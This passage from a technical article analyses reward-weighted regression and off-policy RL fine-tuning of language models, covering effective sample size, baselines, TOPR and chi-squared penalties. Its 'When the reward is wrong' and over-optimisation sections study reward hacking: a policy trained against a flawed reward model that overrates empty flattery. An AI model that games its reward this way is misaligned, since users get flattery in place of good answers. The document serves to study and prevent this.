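| Rise in average reward | β | Usable fraction | Effective size of 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5σ | 2σ | 78% | 7,788 |
| 1σ | σ | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2σ | σ/2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3σ | σ/3 | 0.012% | 1.2 |

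The NVIDIA study's nearly flat weights were at the safe end of this range, with about 96% of the sample usable.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the usable fraction never falls below the reference model's success rate. It approaches that rate as β shrinks, because nearly all the weight goes to the correct answers. If the success rate is 10%, the fraction is 84% at β = 1, 42% at β = 0.5 and 10% at β = 0.1.

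Reweighting data from a different source μ to match π_ref reduces the effective sample size further. If log(π_ref/μ) is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio alone reduces it to exp(−4), or 1.8%, of the original sample. Adding reward weights with β = σ reduces it to 0.7% if the ratio and the reward are independent.

The effective size computed from a batch can be much larger than the true one. In the last row of the table, half of π*'s probability is on responses more than three standard deviations above the reference's average reward. A batch of 100 samples has an 87% chance of containing none of them. Its computed N_eff would still be at least 1, or 1% of the batch, which is about eighty times the true fraction. When every response to a prompt fails, the weights are all equal and the formula gives a perfect N_eff = N, although there is nothing to learn. This happened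 for almost every prompt in Fan's failed run with the 1,024-token limit.

Fan concludes that a supervised warm-up is necessary before this kind of training, whatever the optimiser, because the samples must overlap with the high-reward region. A warm-up on good answers does raise the usable fraction of samples, which improves the estimate of π*. But if the warmed-up model then becomes the reference, the warm-up also changes π* itself.

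The same formula applies to weights on prompts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study training that emphasises hard problems. A model may learn more from those problems, but concentrating on them reduces the effective number of prompts. In their runs on programming problems, accuracy on one attempt and on 100 attempts was highest when the weights peaked at problems the model solved 30–50% of the time.

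### What the remedies cost

Raising β is the simplest remedy. Increasing it from σ/2 to σ raises the usable fraction from 1.8% to 37% but halves the improvement in reward. The bias is easy to understand because the resulting policy is simply closer to the reference.

Clipping caps the weights. With β = σ/2 and every weight capped at five times the uncapped average, the usable fraction rises from 1.8% to 22%, while the improvement falls from 2σ to 1.41σ. Raising β to get the same improvement without clipping would give a usable fraction of only 14%, so clipping works better here. But it introduces a bias by giving the same weight to all responses more than about 1.8σ above the mean, so the model can't learn to prefer exceptional responses to very good ones.

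Normalising per prompt stops one prompt from dominating the others, but it is biased when there are few samples. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time and β is so small that π* is almost always right. With four samples per prompt, 66% of prompts have no correct answer. Normalising gives these prompts the same total weight as the others, so only 34% of the training weight goes to correct answers. With sixteen samples, 81% does. Dropping the prompts with no correct answer would remove their wrong answers from training but favour easier questions, as filtering does.

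With fresh samples for each round, four rounds at β = 2σ can replace one round at β = σ/2. Each round then has an effective sample size of 78% of its batch if the rewards stay normal. This requires generating four batches of text, and any fitting errors carry over between rounds. The convergence proof by Wang and colleagues assumes infinitely many samples, so it doesn't address small effective sample sizes.

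### Learning from bad responses

Because exponential weights are always positive, a bad response loses probability only as other responses gain it. This doesn't change the target, but short runs with few samples may not include the better responses that should displace a bad one.

In *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, the first version of the VAR paper, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argue against giving bad responses negative weights. With a negative weight w, the loss −w log π_θ(y|x) falls without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. The gradient on the response's own logit is proportional to 1 − π_θ(y|x), so it shrinks as training raises the probability towards one but stays near its maximum size as training lowers the probability towards zero. Online training limits this effect because a model rarely samples responses it has made unlikely, but training on a fixed log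 repeats the same bad response on every pass.

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 solutions from Llama 3 8B for each training problem in GSM8K, scored them +1 or −1, and trained the model on them without a KL penalty. Multiplying the log-probabilities by the scores worked at first, but the model collapsed as it moved away from the policy that generated the samples. By the end, most of its solutions were degenerate.

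One compromise is to change the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, weight each logged response by r − V and study the choice of V. A low V makes training mostly about imitating successes, while a high V makes it mostly about suppressing failures. If the model can set each response's probability freely and V is below the data source's average reward r̄, they prove that training converges to

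π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (r̄ − V)

where τ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a data source that produces A, B and C 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Its average reward is 0.55.

| Baseline V | A | B | C | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 32% | 58% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0% | 82% | 18% | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

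Every baseline in the table improves on 0.55, as their theorem guarantees for V below r̄. But in this example the policy loses C, the best response, once V reaches one third, as it does at V = 0.5. Later rounds can't recover C because they sample from the responses that are left. When V is at or above r̄, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the policy usually collapses to a single response. A very low baseline is safer but slower. Arnal and colleagues report that training Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models on reasoning tasks supported using a conservatively low baseline.

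Setting the baseline δ below the average reward gives each response the weight (r − r̄) + δ. The δ term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the logged responses, so *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that this pull towards the older policy guards against overestimated rewards.

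A separate comparison suggests that Asymmetric REINFORCE has a modest advantage over GRPO. In one off-policy setting, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks of 48.4% for Asymmetric REINFORCE and 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE did better on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH500, but worse on the AMC and AIME competition problems.

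Le Roux and colleagues object that a low baseline stabilizes training by reducing the influence of negative examples. Their method, TOPR, keeps a weight of 1 on each success but multiplies each failure's weight by π_θ/μ, capped at 1. As a failure becomes less likely under π_θ, its weight shrinks and it has less effect on the update, so the objective has an upper limit. The cap reduces variance but adds some bias, because a failure that has become more likely than it was under μ doesn't get the extra weight that an exact correction would give it.

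In the GSM8K experiment, TOPR was more accurate than DPO, PPO or the uncorrected loss. Training on successes alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR. Adding failures helped largely on questions the model had rarely or never answered correctly. Le Roux and colleagues also varied the effective balance of successes and failures by changing the baseline. Accuracy was highest when successes made up an effective 10–20% of the data, whether their actual share was 10% or 50%, and dropped markedly when the effective share rose above 50%.

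This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues' advice to emphasise successes, but the losses differ. Arnal and colleagues apply no ratio, so their negative examples keep pushing the policy away, and only a low baseline limits the damage. TOPR's ratio makes negative examples safe enough to use in large numbers. Removing the ratio can also unbalance successes and failures, because their advantages may sum to zero while their contributions to the loss don't (*ASymPO*, 2026). If a success has an average loss of 0.2 per token and a failure has 2.0, with advantages of +1 and −1, the failure contributes ten times as much as the success.

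Even in online training, weighting either successes or failures too heavily can cause problems. Decugis and colleagues trained a 7B and a 32B model on 25,000 programming problems and varied the weight of failures relative to successes. Favouring successes made entropy collapse, because correct solutions tend to be alike. Favouring failures gave fast early progress but later hurt accuracy over 100 attempts. Wrong solutions have little in common, so the updates specific to each one cancelled out, leaving mainly a shared update that made non-code tokens less likely. When failures were favoured, up to 90% of the change in the 7B model was in its output layer, and 78–96% of that layer's change was along a single direction.

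They list Asymmetric REINFORCE among the methods that favour failures, but they write it with a raised baseline, whereas Arnal and colleagues recommend a lowered one. They start their own schedule with equal weights and favour failures only after entropy has fallen below a set level. Reward-weighted regression resembles the extreme that favours successes, but when it trains on a fixed log, the loss of entropy can't affect the next batch of samples.

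### When the reward is wrong

Exponential weights magnify mistakes in the reward. At β = 0.25, overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by exp(4), or about 55, and overrating it by three points multiplies it by exp(12), or about 163,000.

Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses are good and score 1, and almost all the rest are poor and score 0. One response in a thousand is empty flattery, which is also poor, but the reward model gives it a score of 3.

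| Policy | Good responses | Flattery | Average score | Usable fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 100% |
| π* at β = 1 | 40% | 1.5% | 0.44 | 69% |
| π* at β = 0.5 | 55% | 15% | 1.00 | 4.1% |
| π* at β = 0.25 | 6% | 93% | 2.86 | 0.1% |

As β falls, the average score keeps rising, but quality peaks and then collapses. This over-optimisation comes from the target distribution. PPO with the same reward and β has the same optimum, and more samples only bring weighted regression closer to that optimum.

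A small sample can accidentally keep the model from learning to flatter. A batch of 100 responses to one prompt has a 90% chance of containing no flattery, and without flattery the good responses get about 93% of the weight at β = 0.25. So the estimated policy is usually much better than the target policy. If one flattering response does appear among the 100, it gets over 99% of that prompt's weight. Across a large dataset, about one prompt in ten would train the model to flatter, and it might generalise from those prompts to the others.

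Not all errors cause this reversal. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_e. The tilt then raises average true quality by σ_v²/β and the average error by σ_e²/β. Lowering β therefore keeps improving the responses, although it also inflates their scores. The usable fraction of the sample falls to exp(−(σ_v² + σ_e²)/β²), so reward noise reduces it even when the noise doesn't cause a reversal.

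### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. They write the reward as true value plus error. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, they prove that weakening the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true value, as in the normal case. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and almost no gain in true value.

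KL divergence penalizes only the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. If we modify the reference to draw from the responses with rewards above t with an extra probability ε, the KL divergence is roughly ε log(εt³), while the average reward rises by about 1.5εt.

| Threshold t | Extra probability ε | Gain in average reward | KL from reference |
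| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the chance of a reward above t were exp(−t) instead, the same gain would need a KL divergence of at least 12.2. With the heavy tail, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every temperature, so Z(x) is infinite and π* doesn't exist.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Weighted regression can only give large weights to responses in its sample. If a reward model's scores have an upper limit, its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though they may behave that way over the range that training reaches. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward could be different. Light tails also aren't sufficient to prevent failure, because the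 errors in the flattery example are bounded but concentrated on poor responses.

### A chi-squared penalty

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation on fixed data, and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²]

This penalizes the square of the change in probability. In the heavy-tailed table, the chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rise in average reward can't exceed √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference, so any gain must be small when the divergence is small. The same bound applies to the reward model's error alone if its variance is finite.

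The chi-squared divergence also determines the usable fraction of a weighted sample. Normalised weights average to one and their squares average to 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref), so the usable fraction is exactly 1/(1 + χ²). A chi-squared penalty therefore penalises the weight variance that makes a weighted sample unreliable.

With a penalty of βχ² and no KL term, the optimal policy gives each response a weight of

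max(0, 1 + (r(x, y) − λ)/(2β))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Overrating a response by one point now adds to its weight instead of multiplying it. In the flattery example, β = 0.1 gives 98.5% good responses and 1.5% flattery, far better than the KL penalty at any temperature. The protection isn't absolute. At β = 0.01 flattery rises to 10%, and at β = 0.001 it takes over almost completely.

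When no weight reaches zero, λ is the average reward, and the weights are proportional to r − V with V = r̄ − 2β. These are the weights of Asymmetric REINFORCE with a baseline below every reward. So imitating successes with linear weights is exactly optimal under a different penalty, even though it looks like a cruder version of the exponential method.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, uses both penalties and replaces log(π_θ/π_ref) in DPO's loss with π_θ/π_ref + log(π_θ/π_ref). They prove that χPO's performance relative to another policy depends on how well the data covers that policy, not on how well it covers every policy the model could represent. The proof assumes the model can represent the optimal policy for the combined penalty.

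### Measurements of over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then optimised policies against the proxies. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward fitted these curves:

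- best-of-N: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), after which responses get worse as the proxy score increases. Larger proxy models allowed more improvement before the decline.

If the proxies' errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold reward under π* would have kept rising in proportion to d. The measured decline suggests errors were more common or larger among the high-scoring responses, as in the flattery example. The gold reward was also a model's output, so the curves measure departures from that model's preferences and only indirectly from people's.

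More recent evidence is less systematic. Çağatan and Akgün found over-optimisation in 2025, but in online training without exponential weights. Fan predicts that sharp or poorly calibrated rewards will cause over-optimisation in reward-weighted training too, but none of Fan's experiments tests this. A test would require varying β and scoring the resulting models with a reward that wasn't used to train them.
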